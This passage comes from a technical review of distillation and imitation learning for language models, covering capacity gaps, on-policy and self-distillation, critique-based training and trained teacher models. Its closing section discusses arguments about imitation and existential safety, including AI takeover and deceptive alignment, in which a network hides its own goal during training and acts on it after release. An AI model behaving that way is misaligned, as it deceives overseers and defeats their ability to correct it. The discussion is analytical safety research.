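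This is good evidence that a correct solution can be usable for one model and nearly useless for another, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from following the solution. The score does not include attempts made without seeing any of the solution, and a larger student could have solved more of the problems without help. The researchers also sorted the traces by the smallest student's results, so some traces probably landed in the difficult group by bad luck and would have looked better on any second test.

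High recovery doesn't necessarily make a trace worth training on, either. A student that can finish a solution every time may have nothing left to learn from it, as with the first token in the invented table. Li and colleagues found the most room for improvement where recovery was uneven. They had each student match the full probabilities of a teacher one size larger. The smallest student gained 4.3 points on a test of olympiad maths, the next gained 2.6, the 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing and an 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.0.

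### When distillation makes the student worse

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), the best-known evidence for a capacity gap in reasoning, reported that small students could do worse with traces from a stronger teacher, or with longer traces. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated its experiments with the original data and training settings. They also measured each student's score before distillation, which the original study had not done.

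In most cases, copying either teacher lowered the students' scores on the five maths tests, so the original comparison had mainly shown which teacher lowered them less. The students were Qwen models that had already been trained to follow instructions and could do maths reasonably well. In one comparison, the teachers were Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion parameters. In the other, one teacher wrote short traces and the other wrote long ones.

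Kajitsuka and colleagues do not determine the cause. Students trained with fewer parameter updates lost less, so long training on the traces may have overwritten abilities the students already had. This objection applies less to Yang and colleagues' experiment because its students were base models, which had much more to gain from reasoning traces.

The number of updates also explains why mixing traces from both teachers seemed to help. The 2025 paper recommended the mixture, and students trained on it did better, but their training settings led to only a tenth as many updates. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave the other students the same settings, training on the large teacher's traces alone worked at least as well as the mixture.

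They also object to how the original experiment selected its data. It used only problems that both teachers had solved, so that the two sets of traces would differ only in how they were written. This control is sensible, but it removes one of the main advantages of a strong teacher, which is that it can solve problems the weaker one can't. An engineer choosing between the two teachers would keep every correct trace from either.

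### What a stronger teacher adds

For their own tests, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which students still had a lot to learn. They chose 15 puzzle tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. On each one, the teachers' average score was more than 30 points above the students'. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each teacher supplied all the correct traces it could produce from about 150 problems per task.

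The 30-point threshold seems a useful warning. Distillation was unreliable on three tasks that fell just below it. On one of them, counting objects, the largest student's accuracy fell from 82 percent before distillation to between 40 and 56 percent afterwards with each of four teachers.

On the tasks where distillation consistently helped, the researchers looked for the pattern expected from a capacity gap, in which the weaker teacher gives better results with the smallest students but loses this advantage as the students get larger. They found it in 8 of 11 tasks when the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, but in only 2 of 10 when the teachers differed in the length of their traces. In a further test with teachers from Google's Gemma family, they found it in 1 of 5. The effect is real but far from universal, and even in the first comparison neither teacher was clearly better overall.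 Across all 15 tasks and four students, those taught by the larger teacher averaged 68.0 percent and those taught by the smaller one 67.5 percent.

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that if distillation helps at all and one teacher is much stronger than the other, the stronger one is the better choice. The clearest support comes from two tasks, closing brackets in the right order and sorting words alphabetically. In the bracket task, the larger teacher solved 90 training problems and the smaller one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.3 points. The same restriction reduced the difference in the sorting task from 5 points to 1.8.

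The stronger teacher's advantage therefore came mostly from supplying more correct solutions. With equal numbers of examples, the smaller teacher did slightly better, averaging 65.7 percent over the 15 tasks compared with 64.3. We would expect this if its traces were a little easier to learn from. Letting a weaker model try each hard problem several times might produce some of the missing solutions, though the study did not test this.

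These results come mostly from single training runs, and each task had only about 100 test questions, so a difference of a few points on one task means little. Repeating four of the tasks with three random seeds did not change the conclusions about them. The recommendation to use a much stronger teacher is reasonable practical advice, but it is based on only two tasks.

### The same task in 4 turns or in 17

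Both studies used traces of a model reasoning to an answer. A language model agent also has to take actions, such as typing a command or looking up a record, and a stronger demonstrator may be better at this even when it needs no extra knowledge. In *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), the two demonstrators had the same knowledge of the solution.

The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had to carry out tasks in a simulated medical records system. It could reach the records through several interfaces, each with its own syntax for actions. The researchers trained it on successful traces from two interfaces and added 107 practice traces from a third, in which the model types commands into a terminal. The instructions for the practice tasks listed every step of the solution, so the demonstrator only had to follow them.

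One set of practice traces came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other from a version of the 4-billion-parameter student that had already trained on all three interfaces. All the traces passed the same automatic check, but the larger model typically finished in 4 turns and never took more than 6, while the smaller one typically took 17 and once took 287. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that the student completed.

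| Interface at test time | No practice traces | Practice traces from the 4B model | Practice traces from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (practised) | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.7 |
| The benchmark's own | 63.5 | 52.5 | 70.2 |
| Function calls | 47.1 | 57.0 | 50.4 |
| XML | 63.9 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

On the benchmark's own interface, the larger model's traces raised the score by almost 7 points, while the smaller model's lowered it by 11. The smaller model's traces also lowered the score on XML, an interface that never appeared in training. Since the instructions and the other training data were the same, the likely cause is the smaller model's rambling way of working. The student seems to have learned this habit along with the commands, and could carry it over to interfaces it had not practised on.

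This counts against the idea that the best demonstrator is close to the student's own level, since no model could be much closer to this student than a trained copy of itself. However, the copy's traces worked better on the terminal, the interface they were meant to teach. A repeat of that comparison brought the two demonstrators almost level, at 35.2 and 32.0. The margins of error in the table are also around 9 points, so neither result is secure. In a separate set of puzzles, practice traces from the larger model were clearly better when the student had no other training. The student solved 48.8 percent of the easy puzzles after training on them, compared with 21.3 percent after training on the smaller model's traces.

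### Fitting the traces to the student

Choosing among existing traces can't help if none of them suits the student. The alternative is to change what the teacher writes. Some methods have the teacher comment on the student's text, or reward the teacher for explaining well. Others adapt the teacher or its traces before the student starts training.

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, train the teacher to write more like the student, which is close to what Messikommer and colleagues did with their drone. The obvious method, distilling the student into the teacher for a while, helped only at first. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 0.5-billion-parameter student on questions about dates, the student's score initially rose from 30.2 to 38.5. But the teacher also learned the student's mistakes. After 80 steps, the teacher's own score had dropped from 59.2 to 43.8,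 and a student trained on it scored only 29.0.

Their method uses reinforcement learning instead. The teacher writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours those that score better than the others on three counts:

- The student's probabilities are close to the teacher's. At first this counts only the tokens where the two differ most, and later more of them.
- The solution is short, with little penalty for length at steps where both models are unsure how to continue.
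- The answer is correct, which stops the teacher from sinking to the student's level.

Lei and colleagues tested the adapted teachers on four sets of reasoning questions. The average score of students that trained on the teacher's text rose from 37.4 to 41.1 with the Qwen models, and from 23.0 to 25.6 with a smaller pair of Gemma models. When the students matched the teacher's probabilities instead, the gains were 6.3 and 3.0 points.

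The adapted teachers had also become slightly more accurate, which could account for some of the students' improvement, but not all of it. On one set of science questions, the Qwen teacher's score fell from 81.7 to 81.2, while the score of the student trained on its text rose from 36.4 to 41.3. The evidence so far concerns very small teachers and comes from the method's developers. The method also requires access to the teacher's parameters, which rules out most of the strongest commercial models.

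Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, keeps the teacher unchanged but rewrites its reasoning. A separate model, trained on 10,000 conversations with a Qwen model, takes a question and the teacher's answer and writes a reasoning trace connecting them in the style of the Qwen family. Another model learns to distinguish these traces from real ones, while the model writing them learns to make them harder to distinguish. The student, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, then trains on the new traces and the original answers.

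The comparison used 5,000 examples of programming work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When trained on Fable 5's own reasoning, the student solved 64.6 percent of problems in one programming test and 52.4 percent in another. When trained on the rewritten reasoning with the same answers, it solved 68.3 and 59.5 percent. Its scores were about the same either way on three general knowledge tests, in which it answered without writing out any reasoning.

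Wang suggests that the student learns more easily from a familiar style, but the experiment can't separate the effect of style from the effects of other differences between the traces, such as their content. The rewriting model had the answer before it started, so its traces may have been more direct than those of a model that still had to find the answer. The rewriting model had also learned from a Qwen model much stronger than the student.

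The size of the effect is also uncertain. The work has a single author, who uses it to promote a service that sells rewritten traces, and each result comes from one training run. The gain on the first test is six problems out of 164. During training, the score of the student that copied Fable 5's own reasoning fell from 66.5 to 33.5 on that test and then recovered, so the comparison depends a good deal on when training stops. The lead on the second test is more convincing because the student trained on the rewritten traces was ahead at all five points where Wang measured it.

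## How language models are taught on their own attempts

A student model that trains on a teacher's traces learns from text it did not write, even if someone has rewritten the traces in a familiar style. When the student answers a question on its own, one wrong step can lead to a situation the traces don't cover. DAgger addresses this problem in robots by having the expert correct the learner's own attempts. Similarly, a language model can write its own answer and have the teacher mark it.

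### Two training loops

In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learns to predict text that the teacher has already written. On-policy distillation works differently:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and, at each point, gives the probability of every token that could come next.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The student writes new answers, and the loop starts again.

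Later papers credit this method to Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*.

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher, $x$ the question, $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the student's answer and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. A common objective is to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

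This is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. "Reverse" means that it averages over the student's answers. It is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer the student can produce. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text minimises the forward version, which averages over the teacher's answers.

In this invented example, an answer has two tokens. The correct first token is "add", but a student that starts with "multiply" can still recover if it writes "wait" next instead of "so". After "add", the teacher and the student agree. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

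| Text so far | Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | add | 50% | 90% | +0.59 |
| (nothing) | multiply | 50% | 10% | −1.61 |
| multiply | so | 90% | 20% | −1.50 |
| multiply | wait | 10% | 80% | +2.08 |

Here, training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The divergence is 0.51 at the first token and 1.15 after "multiply". The student writes "multiply" half the time, so the second figure is weighted by half and the total is about 1.08.

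The strongest correction in the table is to write "wait" after "multiply". Only one in ten of the teacher's answers begins with "multiply", so a student that trains on them gets little practice at recovering from that mistake. It gets more practice by training on its own answers, half of which begin with "multiply". As the student improves, it makes the mistake less often and spends less of its training on correcting it.

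This approach has two drawbacks. The student has to keep generating new answers, which takes much longer than reading stored ones, and this objective requires the teacher's probabilities, not only its text.

### A teacher that has seen a demonstration

The teacher can be the same model as the student, a method called self-distillation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. As the student, the model sees only the question and writes an answer. As the teacher, it also sees an expert's demonstration for that question and an instruction to write its own answer. In this role, it scores the student's answer.

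The demonstration makes the model a much better teacher. On a test of tool use, which requires turning a request into the correct software command, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 42 percent of the problems alone and all of them with a demonstration. The researchers read 50 of the reasoning traces it wrote as the teacher and found valid reasoning in every one, so it was not merely copying. The teacher's probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

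Shenfeld and colleagues trained the model on three skills separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each new skill, followed by the average score on six older tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. The repair stage in the third row uses on-policy distillation from the original model to restore what fine-tuning damaged.

| Training | Science: new, old | Tool use: new, old | Medicine: new, old |
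|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 65.5 | 42.9, 65.5 | 30.1, 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 66.2, 53.4 | 63.2, 56.0 | 35.5, 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning and a repair stage | 66.0, 60.2 | 63.1, 63.7 | 35.6, 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2, 64.5 | 70.6, 65.4 | 40.2, 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than fine-tuning did and preserved nearly all of the older abilities. Fine-tuning did the most damage to instruction following, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 after training on science, but only to 66.8 with self-distillation. When one model learned the three skills in turn, fine-tuning on each new skill made it worse at the previous ones, whereas self-distillation let it keep them.

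In these comparisons, the self-distilled student has both a different teacher and different training text. Another experiment on tool use changed only who wrote the text, using the model with the demonstration in view as the teacher throughout. Some students imitated answers that this teacher had written, either by predicting the tokens or by matching the teacher's probabilities for them. Both methods beat fine-tuning on the expert's demonstrations, but neither did as well as having the teacher score the student's own answers. This is the most direct evidence here that the student's own attempts matter, though it comes from a single task.

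Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning on demonstrations and took roughly four times as long. But in most cases fine-tuning stopped improving after one pass through the data, so the extra computation might not have closed the gap in performance.

The method also helped when demonstrations contained little reasoning. A model that normally reasons at length scored 31.2 percent on medical questions. Fine-tuning it on answers without reasoning traces shortened its responses and lowered its score to 23.5 percent, while self-distillation raised the score to 43.7 percent and kept most of the length. A short answer is a poor example for a student model that needs to reason to reach it, but it can help a teacher model judge the student's reasoning.

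In another test, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Fine-tuning on questions and answers gave 80 percent accuracy both on further questions and on indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. Self-distillation reached 89 percent on the further questions and 98 percent on the indirect ones. The teacher needed both the article and a worked answer, since accuracy on the further questions fell to 75 percent when it was given only the article.

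Self-distillation depends on the model's ability to use the demonstration. On the science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points better for a 14-billion-parameter model. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using it to turn a model that did not reason at length into one that did, perhaps because the model's teacher did not reason at length either.

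Students also picked up habits that made sense only for the teacher. Some began their answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. This is a harmless case of the imitation gap, because the student copied behaviour that depended on information it lacked. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly removed these phrases, but the researchers call this a heuristic fix.

### Learning from error messages

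A demonstration has to come from someone who can do the task, but even a failed attempt often produces useful information. If a program crashes, the computer may report the faulty line and the input that caused the crash. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the model this message and have it act as the teacher by scoring its original attempt again. If another of the model's attempts at the same problem succeeded, they show the teacher that solution too.

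In one example, the model wrote a function that returned all the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its context, the model gave a lower probability to the part of its code that set the end of the range, even though the feedback didn't specify where the mistake was.

The researchers compared this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model attempts a question several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same adjustment, so when a program fails, training discourages a correct first line as much as the line that caused the crash. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them.

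The score of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on 131 recent programming problems rose from 27.9 to 48.8 percent with self-distillation and to 41.2 percent with GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Both the messages and the scoring of individual tokens helped. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the scores over each attempt, so that every token got the same adjustment, the model still did better than with GRPO but worse than with a separate score for each token.

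They also fine-tuned a student on successful solutions that the model had written while it could see feedback. This student reached 42.7 percent and lost more of its older abilities, even though fine-tuning required twice as much generated text for the same number of training steps. The difference isn't explained by the teacher, which usually improves along with the student in self-distillation but stayed fixed in fine-tuning, because self-distillation with a frozen teacher still peaked at 48.8 percent. Here the student did better by having its own attempts marked than by copying successful solutions.

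What the teacher saw made a difference, as the table shows for a shorter training run.

| What the teacher saw | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The error message | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the student's failed attempt | 44.5% |

Including the student's original failed attempt in the teacher's input seems to have anchored the teacher to it. Before training, 30 percent of the new programs the teacher wrote produced the same output as that attempt, compared with 10 percent when the teacher was given only the message and the successful attempt.

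The benefit again depended on the strength of the model. The advantage over GRPO was small with Qwen models of 0.6 billion parameters, and an older model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with the method than with GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues also kept training a model on a single very hard programming problem while the model tried to solve it. GRPO can't improve the model until it has found a solution, but training on error messages can. With this training, the model needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

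### Written criticism

A critique can explain a mistake and suggest a correction, while an error message shows what happened. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model with critiques that it will not have once training ends. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters criticises the first attempt of a LLaMA model with 8 billion, and the smaller model then tries again.

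Rewarding both attempts in the usual way mostly taught the model to use criticism. In most tasks, its first attempts were no better than if it had trained without critiques. To improve its first attempts, Song and colleagues trained the model to give its revised answer directly in response to the original question.

The size of each update depends on which average is subtracted from the revised answer's score. Suppose correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and that 2 of 8 first attempts are correct but all 8 revisions are correct after criticism. Subtracting the average score of the revisions gives $1 - 1 = 0$, so the model learns nothing from a set of perfect corrections. Subtracting the average score of the first attempts gives $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, so training continues until the model no longer needs the critique.

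In the second method, the model learns to predict the critique as well as to solve the problem. This can help even when every attempt fails, because each failure comes with a critique to predict. If only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a model that learns from success alone may need about 1,000 attempts to get any useful signal.

The table shows the percentage of first attempts after training that were correct. The goal of the puzzle about liars is to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth.

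| Task | Before training | GRPO without critiques | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle about liars | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| General maths | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Competition maths | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains were huge on the puzzles and modest in maths, where the test problems were less like the training problems. Learning from revisions worked much less well when the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct.

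But the GRPO student had no help from a model almost 30 times its size. The comparison shows that criticism adds something to a pass-or-fail reward, but not whether the gain justifies the extra computation. It also doesn't show that criticism is better than demonstration, because the main comparison doesn't include a student trained on solutions written by the 235-billion-parameter model. Adding one would test more directly whether the same expert should demonstrate or teach.

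Revisions are also closer to demonstrations than to marking, because the model trains on text it wrote after seeing a critique, which may differ from anything it would write without one. Song and colleagues tried weighting the revisions to correct for this, but the weights varied so much that training became unstable. They got better results without the correction.

### When moving towards a better teacher makes things worse

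All these methods assume that a student will improve by becoming more like a teacher that does better than it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this assumption can fail even when the teacher is much better and training follows the objective perfectly.

Their proof uses a choice between an excellent answer worth 1 point, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The table shows such a case with invented probabilities. For each answer, an idealised small step of reverse KL takes the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, raises it to a small power (here a tenth), and multiplies the student's probability by the result. The new probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one.

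| Answer | Student | Teacher | Student after a reverse-KL step | Student moved a tenth of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1 point) | 5% | 60% | 7.2% | 10.5% |
| Mediocre (0.5) | 75% | 10% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| Bad (0) | 20% | 30% | 23.5% | 21.0% |
| Average points | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.419 | 0.448 |

The student gives the mediocre answer far more often than the teacher does, so training makes that answer less likely. The lost probability shifts to the other answers, and more of it goes to the bad answer than to the excellent one because the student already gives the bad answer much more often. The average quality of the student's answers therefore falls, even though the teacher's average is much higher.

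In this example the loss is temporary, because a student that matched the teacher exactly would earn 0.65. But training may stop long before that, and a student without the teacher's extra information may never be able to match it.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a forward cross-entropy objective. The student still writes the text, but at each point it minimises

$$-\sum_{a} \pi_T(a \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

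where $a$ ranges over the possible next tokens. For a small step of size $\eta$, this moves every probability the same fraction of the way towards the teacher's, as in the last column of the table. If the teacher earns $\Delta$ more than the student on average, they prove that the student gains about $\eta\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.225$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that is about 0.02 points.

The proof assumes that the situations the student reaches stay fixed during the step, and that the student can represent a small move towards the teacher. The second assumption rules out the four-door game, where the teacher's choice depends on an order of doors that the student can't see. A student that started at the safe door and moved towards this teacher would still lose points. The new objective therefore fixes a flaw in how students copy, but doesn't close the imitation gap.

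An engineer can estimate this objective from tokens that the teacher writes at each point, without knowing the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher could be a commercial model or a person. Shenfeld and colleagues had already found that a forward divergence worked best in their experiments, although they derived their method from the reverse divergence.

Agrawal and colleagues correct a second problem in earlier methods, which adjust each token without considering how it affects later ones. In the two-token example, slightly more than half of the total divergence comes from the disagreement after "multiply". Their method takes this later disagreement into account when adjusting the first token. They also give a two-step problem in which a learner that ignores later disagreement gets stuck at an average reward of 1/3, while one that accounts for it reaches 2/5.

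After five hours of training, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1 percent on science questions with their method and 73.0 percent with Hübotter and colleagues' method. On programming, the scores were 48.2 and 46.7. These gains are fairly small, and because the method changes both the objective and the treatment of early tokens, the results don't show which change helped.

The contrast with demonstration was sharper on a set of 738 very hard maths problems, where every method except GRPO could use the correct solutions. GRPO learned nothing because every attempt failed. Fine-tuning on the solutions made the models worse on most of the maths tests. Agrawal and colleagues' method, which showed the solutions only to the teacher, gave the best results on most of the tests. It also required the student to write answers throughout training, which fine-tuning doesn't, so the two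 methods used different amounts of computation.

### Gains that fade

Self-distillation can also go wrong after a good start. In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model for longer, using settings from Hübotter and colleagues. The table shows the best average score reached by each time on five science and tool-use tests.

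| Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Self-distillation | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Both, depending on the attempt | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |

Self-distillation led after an hour but never improved on its five-hour results, and the training curves show some of the models getting much worse. In Hübotter and colleagues' own runs, self-distillation was still ahead of GRPO after five hours, by less than 2 points on average, so it is uncertain when GRPO overtakes it.

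One cause that Li and colleagues identify is that the teacher marks answers that are already correct. It compares the student's answer with another correct solution and marks it down wherever the two differ. This pushes the student from one good answer towards another for no benefit. On chemistry questions, using self-distillation only for failed attempts kept most of the gains, while using it only for successful ones made the model worse and training less stable.

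The teacher's corrections also become less useful as the student improves, and its predictions become more uncertain. The combined method therefore uses GRPO for successful attempts and self-distillation for failed ones. It gives each token a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta H}$, where $H$ is the teacher's uncertainty about that token and $\beta$ sets how strongly uncertainty reduces the weight, so confident corrections affect the student more.

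Another possible cause is brevity. Hübotter and colleagues reported that their models' answers were less than a third as long as those of models trained with GRPO and usually more accurate, which they saw as an advantage. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote "Wait" 25 times and got the answer wrong, while theirs answered correctly in about a seventh of the length. But Li and colleagues cite research that attributes a similar collapse in maths to models no longer expressing uncertainty. A teacher that has already seen a solution has little reason to hesitate or check its work, which is also why the expert in Tiger Door ignored the button. A student that copies the teacher's confidence may not check its own work when it needs to.

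### Rewarding a teacher for the student's understanding

So far the teacher has been a model that happens to know more than the student. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) train a model specifically to teach. Their teacher, developed at Sakana AI, sees both the question and the correct solution and writes an explanation connecting them. The student then trains on text that presents this explanation as the student's own reasoning, followed by the solution.

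The teacher earns its reward from how a student model responds to the explanation. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the $t$-th token of the solution after reading the question and the explanation. Let $k_t$ be the KL divergence, at the $t$-th token of the explanation, between the probabilities of the teacher, which has seen the solution, and those of the student, which hasn't. The reward is

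$$r = \Big(\operatorname{avg}_t \ell_t + \alpha \min_t \ell_t\Big) - \lambda \Big(\operatorname{avg}_t k_t + \alpha \max_t k_t\Big),$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 3$. The first part is high if the explanation makes the solution likely. The second is a penalty for steps that would surprise a student who doesn't yet know where the argument is going. The minimum and maximum keep one baffling step from disappearing into the average of a long explanation.

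Without the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, which makes the solution very likely but doesn't teach the student how to find it. Students of that teacher averaged 34.1 percent on the three main tests, worse than before training. Removing only the minimum and maximum reduced the average from 49.5 to 47.4 percent and led the teacher to pad its explanations with repeated steps.

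This reward lets the teacher learn from every explanation, even on problems it could never solve. A model that learns only from correct answers gets no training signal until it produces one.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher with 7 billion parameters and used its explanations to train students with 7 and 32 billion. The main comparison is with traces that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the same problems and another model then tidied up. The table shows the average score on two maths tests and one graduate-level science test.

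| Source of the traces | Number of problems | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 42.4 | 65.6 |
| Trained 7B teacher | 1,000 | 47.4 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 46.6 | 71.5 |
| Trained 7B teacher | 17,000 | 49.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher did better in every comparison, and its lead was largest when there were fewer problems. It could teach a student more than four times its size. But some of the differences are small. With 17,000 problems, its 3.3-point lead on the competition maths test for each student amounts to one problem out of 30. For the larger student, the researchers also generated up to 16 explanations per problem to find one that was short enough.

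The small teacher also had access to the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 did not, and might have written better lessons with them. The small teacher also partly depended on DeepSeek-R1, because it first practised the format on traces derived from DeepSeek-R1, and the student that scored its explanations had trained on the same kind of traces.

An experiment on the reward itself avoids some of these problems. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, the researchers had it write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by the reward. They then trained one student on the top-ranked explanations, another on the second-ranked, and so on. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better, with a correlation above 0.89. Training on the top-ranked explanations alone produced 90 percent of the gains from training on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The same model wrote every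 explanation with the solution in view, so this is good evidence that the reward measures something useful to students.

The closest comparison of an expert with a teacher used two models of the same size, one trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems and the other to explain solutions. Each wrote traces for a 7-billion-parameter student, which then went through reinforcement learning itself. The problem solver's student averaged 38.6 percent, slightly less than an untrained model. That rose to 43.9 percent when GPT-4.1-mini improved the traces first. The trained teacher's student averaged 50.5 percent. The solver and the teacher did not train on the same problems, and only the teacher practised on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to what each was rewarded for.

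Cetin and colleagues matched the number of problems and the way the students trained, but not the total computation needed to produce the lessons. Their teacher wrote about 128,000 practice explanations during its own training, compared with the 17,000 explanations that the students used. The teacher ran on a single machine with eight processors. DeepSeek-R1 is a far larger model, but its traces were already available.

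Training a teacher is easier to justify if it can teach other subjects. The researchers tested theirs on a number puzzle it had not trained on, in which a player combines several numbers to reach a target. Without further training, the teacher wrote explanations for 16,000 solved puzzles, and its student did better than a model trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning. A program could generate the solutions for these puzzles, but the teacher could not explain a problem that nobody has solved, because it needs a solution to work from.

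## What imitation offers for safety and scale, and what teaching may add or put at risk

Training a teacher takes extra work, while imitation needs only a record of people doing things, and for language an enormous record already exists. People wrote it to argue, sell things or share recipes, with no learner in mind.

Demonstrations are scarcer for skills that few people have. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that only experts can provide examples of expert work, whereas people who couldn't do a task themselves can often judge the result. Even a perfect imitator can be faster and more consistent than its source but otherwise no better, so the paper predicts that other methods will overtake imitation in the long run. But it also argues that a machine that copies a well-meaning person closely enough should behave as well as she does.

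### Why copying people may be safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the worst outcome, in which a machine takes control of the world and people die out. Their argument has five steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans with such control would accept human extinction.
3. A machine that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human.
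4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So it would probably not do this.

Ordinary copying errors do little to weaken the conclusion, although the robot that drifted off the expert's path and hit a wall may make the fourth step look doubtful. That robot failed through clumsiness, while taking over the world would require a long series of competent actions that nobody had demonstrated. The first step seems weaker, because it describes people with ordinary means. Nobody has ever had a million copies of herself working day and night, so we have no record of what a person would do with them.

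The conclusion is also narrow, since it covers only the risk that an imitator exterminates people. A faithful imitation of a swindler will still swindle them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model trained on human text absorbs malicious behaviour, including the pursuit of power, and that its operators can't foresee every context that might bring this out. Cohen and Hutter could accept all of this without giving up their conclusion.

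Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, and they hedge most on one adapted from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). It concerns deceptive alignment, in which part of a neural network comes to pursue its own goal and represents the fact that it is in training. That part could then predict human behaviour accurately, so that training leaves it unchanged, and act on that goal after release. Until release, the network's answers would look the same as an honest imitator's.

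Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, predicting people requires knowing a lot about the world, but a part of the network that exists only because it improves predictions doesn't need to believe that those predictions will later affect the world. Second, the network must also contain a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only approves this result, which is a trivial task, so training should replace it with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. The scheming part can't protect itself, because approving or not approving gives it too little control over the updates.

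They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because they don't know how future networks will be built, and in some designs the two parts could share parameters. The first reply also looks weaker for language models, whose training text includes descriptions of how companies train and release them. A network would still have to connect those descriptions with its own outputs, but it wouldn't have to discover the idea of training itself. Neither the objection nor the replies are based on experiments.

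David Krueger raises another objection, about expert demonstrations. If a learner sees only excellent work, "achieve this as well as possible" might describe that work more simply than "do this as a person would", and the learner might then pursue the goal by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that a learner has to account for its whole record, and that even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like seizing power to make sure of success.

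That reply applies only to learners that copy. A machine that uses inverse reinforcement learning may pursue the goal it infers in ways that no person demonstrated. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead dangerous, because training makes them as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. A teacher who maximises $J(A(d))$ also rewards competence over resemblance to people, so the argument doesn't apply to her learner. It also doesn't fully apply to a language model that first imitates people and then trains on rewards.

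Staying close to human behaviour can also limit how well a machine performs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares an imitator with an agent that assumes the worst when it is unsure and asks a human mentor for help less and less often. It argues informally that the pessimistic agent would do better than its mentor, because people often fail to use patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real.

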